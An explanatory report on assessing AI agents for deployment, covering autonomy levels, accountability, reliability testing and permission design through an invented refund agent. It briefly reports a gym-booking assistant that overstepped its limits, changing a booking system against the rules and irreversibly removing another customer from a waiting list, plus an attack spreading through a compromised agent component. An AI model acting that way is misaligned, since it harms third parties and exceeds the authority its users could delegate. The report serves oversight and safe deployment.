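# Assessing whether autonomous AI agents are ready for deployment without losing human accountability

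## What is being judged when an AI agent is called ready?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers add instructions, a memory and a control loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines in its glossary as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, then repeating. Companies already use agents for programming, customer service and routine office work. Each company has to decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work, and calling an agent ready means taking a position on that question.

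"Agent" has no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA instead describes common features, chiefly some independent planning and action towards a goal set by a user. Action matters most for judging readiness. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a refund, a person still has to act before any money moves, whereas an agent with access to the payment system can move the money itself. Six national cyber security agencies make the same distinction in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), where generative AI makes content for people to use or act on, while agentic AI can plan and act without waiting for them.

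In Australia, an AI assistant asked to get its user into gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's August 2026 notice, which relied on a report by ABC News. If the assistant had only been able to suggest the removal, the user could have said no.

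One invented example is an agent that handles customer refunds. The company that uses it receives 1,000 refund requests each working day. A person takes 6 minutes to handle one, so handling them all by hand takes 100 staff-hours a day. The agent decides 950 of the 1,000 correctly when it works alone. It can answer questions, issue refunds, change the bank details used for payments, and delete accounts.

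These figures don't establish whether the agent is ready, because they don't show which of the four things it is allowed to do on its own, who checks its work, or who answers to a customer whose account it wrongly deletes.

### Who controls what

Several parties contribute to the answers. The vendor sells the agent or the product containing it. The integrator connects it to an organisation's data, tools and procedures. The deployer uses it in its own work and on its own authority. The overseer is a person whose job is to review, approve, correct or stop what the agent does. One company can hold several of these roles, as a bank does when it builds an agent for its own staff.

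In the invented refund case, the vendor picks the model and decides whether the product has an approval step. The integrator decides whether the agent's login to the payment system can change records or only read them. The deployer switches account deletion on or off and decides how many clerks to keep for reviewing. The overseer approves or refuses the refund on the screen. The overseer's power is the narrowest of the four and depends on the others. A clerk can't refuse a payment if the product has no button for refusing, or if the deployer gives her only ten seconds to look.

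Gaps open between the roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the software frameworks with which developers build agents and lists what each one leaves for the deployer to add. LangGraph, for instance, has checkpoints and can interrupt an agent before or after a step, but the deployer must supply the model of authority. The agent stops, in other words, and nobody has yet settled who may tell it to go on. The Claude Agent SDK has a permission model, but the deployer must add the record of where data and actions came from. These frameworks change by the quarter, so the particular gaps will date. The reason to ask about them won't. IMDA warns that having several actors in an agent's life cycle diffuses accountability, and advises organisations to define responsibilities both internally and with outside vendors. (The legal duties of each party are a separate matter.)

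### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do without a person's involvement, not what it is able to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the decades-old engineering practice of grading automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. For AI agents, it adopts the newer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the user's role.

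They fix one agent and one request to show that the role can change while everything else stays the same. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when asked, and offers code completions once the user opens a code editor. Feng and colleagues think the "copilot" metaphor, as in Microsoft Copilot, fits this level.
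2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work: the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment. OpenAI's product Operator belongs here, despite its name.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user which literature deserves a deeper look and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking the work over.
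4. **Approver.** The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments. It turns to the user when it is stuck, say at a login screen, or when it needs a sign-off, for example on a report format it has already chosen.
5. **Observer.** The agent turns the request into a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, with nothing in between.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the refund example, that is the customer, who should not approve their own refund. The overseer's role is the one that matters for readiness, so the level should describe what the clerk does. The level can also differ between actions. For example, the same agent might answer questions with a clerk as observer and issue refunds with a clerk as approver.

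Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. An agent that does very well on benchmarks has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped task. They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency, so one that can only call a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy. IMDA draws much the same distinction with the term "action-space", the range of actions that the deployer permits. The refund agent's action-space consists of its four powers, and its autonomy depends on how often it has to ask.

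A vendor with a more capable model doesn't have to give it more autonomy, though it is easy to confuse the two in sales talk. Capability does limit how much autonomy it is sensible to grant, and Feng and colleagues accept that it influences autonomy. The levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 link the two more closely, with higher autonomy arriving as capabilities progress, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them.

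The measurement that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't quite fit their own argument. Testers would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human involvement round by round until it passes a threshold. The amount of involvement at that point determines the agent's autonomy level, and an agent that passes alone is level 5. This measures the least help the agent needs to pass, which seems to be a fact about its capability. A deployer could still make the same agent ask before every click. The result is better read as the highest level of autonomy the test supports, and it doesn't settle how far below that level the deployer should set the agent.

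### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wrote about the institutions of the European Union, where he thought people used "accountability" for almost anything good. He proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

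Applied to agents, the definition requires an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision to those entitled to ask and to bear consequences for it. This calls for a named owner within the deploying organisation who answers for the agent's work and has the power to change or suspend it.

Bovens holds that transparency is not enough for accountability in this narrow sense, because records can be open without any particular forum scrutinizing them. A complete log of the refund agent's actions makes nobody accountable if nobody ever has to defend those actions. Control is not enough either, because orders and rules direct conduct in advance, whereas an account is given afterwards and includes reasons. An off-switch is useful, but it doesn't settle who must explain what the agent did.

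Legal liability and accountability overlap but are not the same. Bovens lists courts as one of at least five kinds of forum, alongside political bodies, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or clients. Consequences can be informal, such as the damage to a career from having to explain oneself in public. He argues that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because consequences are possible, whether or not the forum imposes any. A company could therefore pay compensation for a wrongly deleted account without anyone there explaining the deletion, and a manager may have to justify to her board a run of bad refunds that broke no law.

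The accountable party is not always the one who caused the outcome. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen's description of accountability, which includes setting standards for conduct and being able to sanction it, as well as assigning causality. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for what officials did. The gap between causing an outcome and being accountable for it is wider with software. The refund agent causes a wrong refund in the ordinary sense, and it can generate an explanation on request, but a forum can't fine it, dismiss it or embarrass it. The actor in Bovens's account is a person or an organisation, and an agent is neither. This matters for the autonomy scale because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. If a second agent approves every payment, the arrangement can count as level 4 even though no person answers for any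 of it.

Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example with AI agents. Planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, the logs are fragmented, and it is hard to tell which component or design choice was at fault. One of Bovens's remedies is to make the person at the top answer for everyone below, though he points out that the sanction may then bear little relation to what that person did. Naming an owner for an agent is a similar remedy with the same weakness. Giving the owner real power to suspend the agent partly meets this objection, since she then answers for something she could have stopped.

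### Why a model cannot be ready

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, shows that the model scores vendors like to quote can determine little about an agent's readiness. The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent reads a patient's record, answers a question about it, and states how confident it is. One such question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Some of the answers then go to a clinician under an oversight policy, which is the rule for which answers are sent to a person and when.

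Two agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of staff time. Working alone, an agent on GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and one on Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for agent and clinicians together, the GPT-5.4 agent needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the Sonnet 5 agent 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues make the general point that what matters is whether the wrong cases can be identified and sent to a human. These figures come from one workflow and one sort of policy, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in other work, such as handling refunds.

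Permissions matter at least as much as reviewers. If the hypothetical refund agent can only answer questions, a mistake needs only a correction, but if the same model, with the same accuracy, can also change bank details, a mistake can send a customer's money to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent whose owners add a third-party scheduling component and grant broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component and uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A better model would not obviously have helped, because the fault lay in the permissions and the weak separation between the agents.

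A verdict of "ready" therefore has to specify the job, the permissions and the reviewers, and it can expire. Feng and colleagues apply this in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or a changed environment can invalidate the certificate, even if the model is the same.

### Three tests

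The first test is reliability, which means that the agent and its reviewers together handle enough cases correctly for the work. The second is effective human control, which means that the overseers can notice a bad action and stop it in time. A refund agent could pass the first test while its clerks approve everything without reading it, and the company wouldn't find out until the agent started to go wrong.

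The third test is whether someone can still account for the agent's decisions as their volume grows. A clerk who spends 6 minutes on a request can usually say why she refused it. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, so at 1,000 requests a day somebody must be able to explain a decision that perhaps no person saw when it was made. A reliable agent doesn't guarantee this. The procedure of Chatrath and colleagues looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target and any further constraints the deployer sets. If the agent meets the target on its own and review costs money, the cheapest policy sends nothing to a person. Whether anyone can still answer for the result depends on whether the deployer made that a separate requirement.

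## Is the agent reliable enough for the work?

The hypothetical refund agent decides 950 of every 1,000 requests correctly, but very different agents could have that same 95% average. One might get every disputed charge wrong and everything else right, while another fails on 50 unrelated requests one day and a different 50 the next. The mistakes could be clumsy replies or payments to strangers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of agent benchmarks, most of which report a mean success rate. The mean doesn't separate predictable failures from random ones, and it gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file.

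### Errors over a long job

Most of an agent's work takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99^20) and 100 steps 37% of the time. To complete 95% of 20-step jobs without a mistake, it would have to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

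Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a customer's first message will probably get several later steps wrong too, so its mistakes cluster in fewer jobs and more jobs have none. If all the mistakes fell in the same jobs, 99% of jobs would be error-free. The 82% figure for independent steps is close to the worst case, because 20 steps with a 1% error rate each can spoil at most 20% of jobs. It is also pessimistic because it treats every mistake as fatal. An agent can repeat a database search that went wrong, but it may not be able to recover a payment that has left the bank.

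Suppose the hypothetical refund agent takes five steps to handle an ordinary request. An accuracy of 99% per step then gives the vendor's overall figure of 95%, but that figure applies only to these short requests. If the deployer later gives the agent disputed charges that take 20 steps, the same accuracy per step gives 82% overall.

### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this, pass^k, in *τ-bench*. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it can be high even for an unreliable agent.) Their benchmark simulates customer service: a language model plays the customer, the agent has tools and a set of policy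 rules, and the score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, can distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two refund agents are each right 95% of the time. One always handles the same 95% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 95%. The other has a 95% chance of success on each attempt at any request, so its pass^8 is 66%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. With k = 8, the result is 1 for the first agent and about 0.7 for the second.

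Pass^k matters because two customers with the same complaint should get the same decision, and because a tester who has seen the agent handle a case correctly wants to know whether it will do so again. It is not the share of customers who get the right answer, since a real customer asks for a given refund only once. Consistency also makes failures easier to manage. If the consistent agent's 5% of failures are all disputed charges, the deployer can send disputed charges to a clerk. But if nobody notices the pattern, the same kind of customer gets the wrong decision every time.

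Rabanser and colleagues ran the widest recent test of these properties. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks (such as web research) from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. Their 12 metrics cover consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability (whether stated confidence matches results) and safety (how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows).

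The metric for consistency of results takes the share p of runs that succeed on a task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0 if the agent solves it half the time, and 0.36 if the agent solves it four times in five. The metric ignores accuracy by design, so it should be read alongside a measure of accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy improved greatly over two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several did worse when the same instruction was reworded. This is a problem for customer-facing agents because customers word the same request,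 such as asking for a refund, in different ways.

Safety improved more. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is a concern for anyone planning to connect an agent to a payment system.

The study has limits that affect how far its main result can be trusted. The airline set was cut from 50 tasks to 26 after earlier research found errors in the other 24, which leaves few tasks for comparing 15 models. The researchers used one software setup per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. The overall score is an equally weighted average of three of the four properties. The researchers left out safety because good behaviour 99% of the time would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A different weighting of the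 three could show more progress or less. The separate results on consistency and rewording don't depend on the weighting and are more useful to a deployer.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Vendors also quote how long a task their model can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than the expert.

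The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

The horizon at a required success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. At 95%, the invented refund agent's level, this gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 5 minutes, which is an extrapolation and probably too low. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR found that these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80%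 horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon was then between four and five times the 80% horizon, close to the fivefold gap that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported for earlier models.

The horizons are imprecise in other ways. They are based on about 230 tasks, and the confidence intervals often extend to half or double the estimate. Only 31 of the tasks take a person 8 hours or more, even after METR (2026) raised the number from 14 in its January release. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the suite can't measure the strongest models' horizons precisely.

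Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

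An agent's time horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over every shorter task, as METR (2026) says in a note on the measure's limits. The note adds that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where nobody can easily check the result. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and varies on the rest. A deployer who could tell in advance which group a task falls into could use the agent much more reliably than the 50% figure suggests.

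### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues built their procedure, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), around that kind of sorting. They test deployment reliability, the share of cases that the agent and its human reviewers together handle correctly under a stated oversight policy. In their clinical-audit study, the procedure had four steps.

1. Define success for the workflow. An audit counted as a success if the agent's verdict matched the reference verdict, which could be yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous. A deployer can also require a sound process. For refunds, success might mean the right amount to the right account after an identity check.
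2. Choose an oversight policy on one set of cases. The researchers used a random half, 375 cases. They tried many thresholds for the agent's stated confidence on the saved runs, accepting answers at or above the threshold and sending the rest to a clinician. They picked the threshold that needed the least review while reaching the target plus a margin of 5 percentage points.
3. Freeze the policy. Nobody may move the threshold after this.
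4. Test it on the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. A deployer whose policy fails can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

The reliability formula is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the accuracy of the cases that people review. Nothing in it requires the agent to be good on average. An agent with mediocre overall accuracy can do well if its confidence is high on the cases it gets right and low on the ones it gets wrong.

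The freezing and the margin both guard against luck. If someone tries 30 thresholds and keeps the best, part of that threshold's score comes from the particular cases in the sample and will vanish on new ones. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of policies qualified with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it.

At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were nearly equal in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed about 10 percentage points more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet 5 had assigned higher confidence to the right one roughly 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60% of the time, neither of which is impressive. Across all 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer can't judge it from an accuracy leaderboard.

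The 10-point gap in review doesn't deserve much weight. Both policies far exceeded the target on the held-out cases, with the Sonnet 5 policy reaching 85.6% and the GPT-5.4 policy 82.8%. Agents tend to repeat the same few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can move a policy from too little review to much more than the target requires. Chatrath and colleagues report a case where this reversed the expected order. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but Qwen's policy required review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax's. Comparing systems over many targets is fairer than comparing them at one.

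GLM-5.2 was the system that failed. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just over the target, so a company that looked only at the estimate would have deployed it. But the lower bound was 72.5%, which was below the target. Only 10.9% of its cases were reviewed, the smallest share of any system, so the result depended almost entirely on the agent's own accuracy, and 375 cases were too few to measure that precisely enough. Even perfect reviewers would not have made the policy pass, because they would have seen so little of the work.

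Gemini-3.1-Pro passed, but not in a useful way. It stated only five different confidence values, and the one policy that reached the target plus the margin sent every case to a clinician. The 90% result was therefore the accuracy that the researchers had assumed for the clinicians.

They assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time and did not measure it. This is the weakest part of the study, though they say so openly and report how low reviewer accuracy could fall before each policy failed. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna's needed 89.0%, only one point below the assumed figure. Reviewers also get the cases the agent was least sure of, which may be harder for people too. The assumption also capped every policy at 90%, and at a target of 85% every system needed review of more than 90% of cases.

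READY is a preprint by employees of Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so gains if companies decide they need tests like this. Any deployer can repeat the procedure on its own cases, so the logic doesn't depend on trusting Scale.

### The refund agent's numbers

Under its oversight policy, the invented refund agent sends its 200 least confident decisions each day to clerks and carries out the other 800 itself. Of those 800, 784 (98%) are correct. Before any review, the agent is right on 950 of all 1,000 decisions, so it must be right on 166 (83%) of the 200 it sends to clerks.

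If the clerks are right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.964. The other rows change only the quality of the review.

| Who decides the 200 reviewed cases | Correct out of 200 | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 200 | 984 (98.4%) |
| Clerks who are right 90% of the time | 180 | 964 (96.4%) |
| Nominal review that repeats the agent's 83% | 166 | 950 (95.0%) |
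| Clerks who are right 80% of the time | 160 | 944 (94.4%) |

Nominal review is sign-off by someone who lacks the time, information, skill or power to refuse. The clerk approves whatever the agent proposed, so reliability stays at the 95.0% the agent reaches alone, even though the company pays for 200 reviews a day. Clerks who are right less than 83% of the time reduce reliability below that level. Even perfect reviewers would leave 16 mistakes a day among the 800 decisions they never see, so the company can't reach a 99% target unless the agent sends more cases for review or gets better at choosing which ones to send.

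Sorting the cases makes a large difference here. If the company picked the 200 cases at random, the agent would be right on 95% of them, and clerks with 90% accuracy would introduce more errors than they corrected. Overall reliability would fall to 94%.

None of these figures has a margin of error yet. Suppose the company tests the whole arrangement, including the clerks, on 250 held-out requests and gets 241 right, or 96.4%. The 95% lower confidence bound is only about 94%, which is too low to show that the arrangement meets a 95% target. With 964 right out of 1,000, the bound rises to about 95.3%, which is high enough.

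### Rare and severe failures

A reliability figure counts a wrongly deleted account as one mistake, the same as a refund a few cents short. Chatrath and colleagues let the deployer add a separate limit on severe failures, but it is hard to get evidence that an agent meets such a limit. If an agent wrongly deletes an account in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no wrongful deletions in 3,000 independent cases is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So it takes about 3,000 cases without a wrongful deletion to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one wrongful deletion occurs during the test, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700 cases. A claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases with no wrongful deletions.

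A test of that size may still provide little assurance. At the refund agent's volume, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000 means nearly one wrongly deleted account every working day.

The 3,000 cases must also be ones where the failure could have happened. If only 1 request in 100 involves deleting an account, 3,000 clean requests include about 30 deletions, which support only the claim that fewer than about 1 deletion in 10 is wrong. Running 300 cases ten times each doesn't help much. Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of a case as one case, and they group cases that share a patient or customer because such cases tend to fail together.

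METR has the same problem when people ask for a 99% time horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could substantially change the result. When failures are rare and severe, it will often be easier for a deployer to withhold a permission than to prove that the agent can be trusted with it.

### Test cases and live cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the work the agent will handle. Suppose the refund agent is right on about 97% of simple requests and 77% of disputed ones. On a test set with 10% disputes, it scores 95%. If 30% of live requests are disputes, the same agent scores 91%. A larger test set with the same 10% share of disputes would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would still overstate the agent's accuracy on live requests.

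Benchmarks tend to favour tidy work. METR says its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge of what went before. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the work as a whole. METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

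In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to conclude that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. He is criticizing forecasts of AI progress, and research inside an AI company is very different from handling customer refunds. Still, a deployer has the same reason to trust results from its own cases over a public benchmark.

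The answers in the test set also have to be right. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the τ-bench tasks that contained errors, measured accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results more closely. The faulty answers had made agents look overconfident when they were correct. A company that builds a test from its own records usually treats past staff decisions as the correct answers, and some of those decisions were wrong.

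A deployer can collect realistic cases by running the agent in shadow mode, in which it proposes actions on live requests and nobody carries them out. These cases have the right mix of requests, including badly written ones, but they won't show how customers react to the agent and may include few deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study, so a good score on their metrics is no evidence of how the agent handles fraudsters.

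### What to test again after a change

Requalification means retesting an agent and its oversight policy after a change that could invalidate the earlier evidence. Chatrath and colleagues sort changes by how much of that evidence remains valid. The examples in the last column are invented.

| What changes | What the deployer must do | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption, such as the reliability target, the cost of review or the accuracy of reviewers | Recalculate from the saved results | The company raises its target from 95% to 96% |
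| The definition of success or the scoring method | Score the saved runs again if they contain everything the new definition needs, and otherwise rerun the cases | A skipped identity check now counts as a failure |
| The model, instructions, tools, environment or kind of case | Run the agent again and repeat the whole procedure | The vendor replaces the model, or the company starts selling in another country |

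To apply these rules, the company has to know exactly what it tested. The researchers attach each result to a record of the versions of the agent, model, environment, cases and scoring rules. If a vendor updates the model without changing the product name, that record no longer matches the agent in use, and the company may not hear about it. Even if the new model is more accurate, the confidence threshold may not suit it, because it was chosen for the old one. If the new model reports 100% confidence on most requests, as some Gemini models did in the clinical study, a threshold of 90% sends almost nothing to the clerks.

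Recalculating is harder than it looks in the table. If a higher target calls for a new threshold and the company has already seen the held-out results, the company needs fresh cases under READY's rule against retuning. Reviewer accuracy can also change without anyone recording it. If the company halves the number of clerks, the saved runs still describe the agent correctly, but someone has to measure the clerks' accuracy again.

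An agent can become less reliable even when the company changes nothing, because customers' requests and the surrounding software may drift from the test conditions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals. Chatrath and colleagues agree that monitoring after deployment matters, but they do not specify which signs of decline should trigger a new qualification.

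## Which actions should an agent be allowed to take without asking?

A deployer that can't show an agent performs an action reliably can forbid the action, or let the agent propose it and wait for a person to approve it. Approvals take staff time, and an agent that asks about everything saves little work, so the deployer has to decide which actions need approval. That decision depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, how soon someone would notice an error, and whether the person who delegated the action had the authority to do so.

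### Four properties of an action

Undoing an action means undoing its consequences as well as the database entry. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse because of what it sets off, such as a contract or a sale. A clerk can restore a customer's old bank details in seconds, but that doesn't bring back a refund already sent to the new account.

It is easy to underestimate how far an action reaches. A single edit may correct one customer's refund, or it may correct the refund rule for everyone who asks later. IMDA's risk factors include whether an agent can change data or only read it, and whether it can access systems outside the company.

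The time it takes to notice an error matters because many actions are reversible only for a while. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a wrongly deleted account on day 10 but not on day 40. Errors also accumulate until someone notices, and overpayments can accumulate longer than underpayments because underpaid customers complain quickly and overpaid ones mostly keep quiet. IMDA's list of risk factors, which it calls non-exhaustive, and the register of consequential actions in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) both omit the time it takes to notice an error, and both would be better if they included it.

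People can delegate only the authority they have. The user of the gym-booking assistant could give up their own place on a waiting list but had no right to remove another customer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires. The World Economic Forum also limits delegation when one agent calls another, so that the second agent may do only what both have permission to do.

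A deployer should check authority first rather than average these properties, because an action that nobody involved had the right to take is wrong even if it is small and easy to reverse. A clerk who may refund up to $200 can't authorize an agent to refund $500, either in advance or by approving the refund when the agent asks. If the action is authorized, a bad result on just one of the other properties is often enough reason for the agent to ask first.

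IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company in Singapore that sorted its own work in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, now go to an agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

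Dayos calls the actions in the 60% group fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the person read or copied in the meantime. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is also the person who requested access, so the confirmation is no check on whether they should have it.

### Permissions for the refund agent

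The World Economic Forum sorts actions into independent, conditional and prohibited. The table applies those categories to the invented refund agent, with invented limits.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Independent | The company can correct a wrong answer, which reaches one customer. An answer that promises money counts as a refund. |
| Refund up to $100 to the card the customer paid with | Independent, within a daily total | Each loss is small and the money returns to where it came from. Overpaid customers rarely complain, so a clerk checks a weekly sample. |
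| Change bank details | Conditional: the customer confirms through the email address on file, then a clerk approves | A clerk can restore the old details but perhaps not a payment sent to the new ones. The person asking may be an impostor, and the real customer may notice only when money fails to arrive. |
| Delete an account | Prohibited: the agent may deactivate the account and pass the request to a clerk | Deletion becomes permanent when the backups expire, and the customer may not notice before then. |

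Refunds above $100 go to a clerk. The agent can issue smaller refunds without asking only because the money goes back to the original card. If it could send $100 to any account, an impostor with an order number could collect it, and the company would have to treat even a small refund like a change of bank details.

A deployer can redesign a dangerous action instead of guarding it, for example by having the agent deactivate accounts rather than delete them. A deactivated account looks closed to the customer, but a clerk can quickly reopen it if the request turns out to be false. The company also avoids the long test needed to show that wrongful deletions are rare.

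### Limits the model can't override

IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit in its prompt. An instruction such as "never delete an account" is text that the model processes along with customers' messages and tool results. The model can misread it or give more weight to something a customer wrote, and the surrounding software can drop it when a conversation gets too long. If the company instead gives the agent a login with no right to delete accounts, the database rejects the command whatever the model outputs.

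An integrator can test each of these limits before the agent goes live.

| Control | Refund example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent has its own login, which can read orders and request refunds but can't delete accounts | Send a delete command straight to the database with the agent's login and check that the database rejects it |
| Spending caps | The payment service rejects any unapproved refund over $100 and stops at the daily total | Request $100.01, then send many small refunds at the same moment until they should exceed the total |
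| Separate test and live systems | Test logins don't work on live data | Try the test login on the live system, then run test refunds and check that no live record changes |
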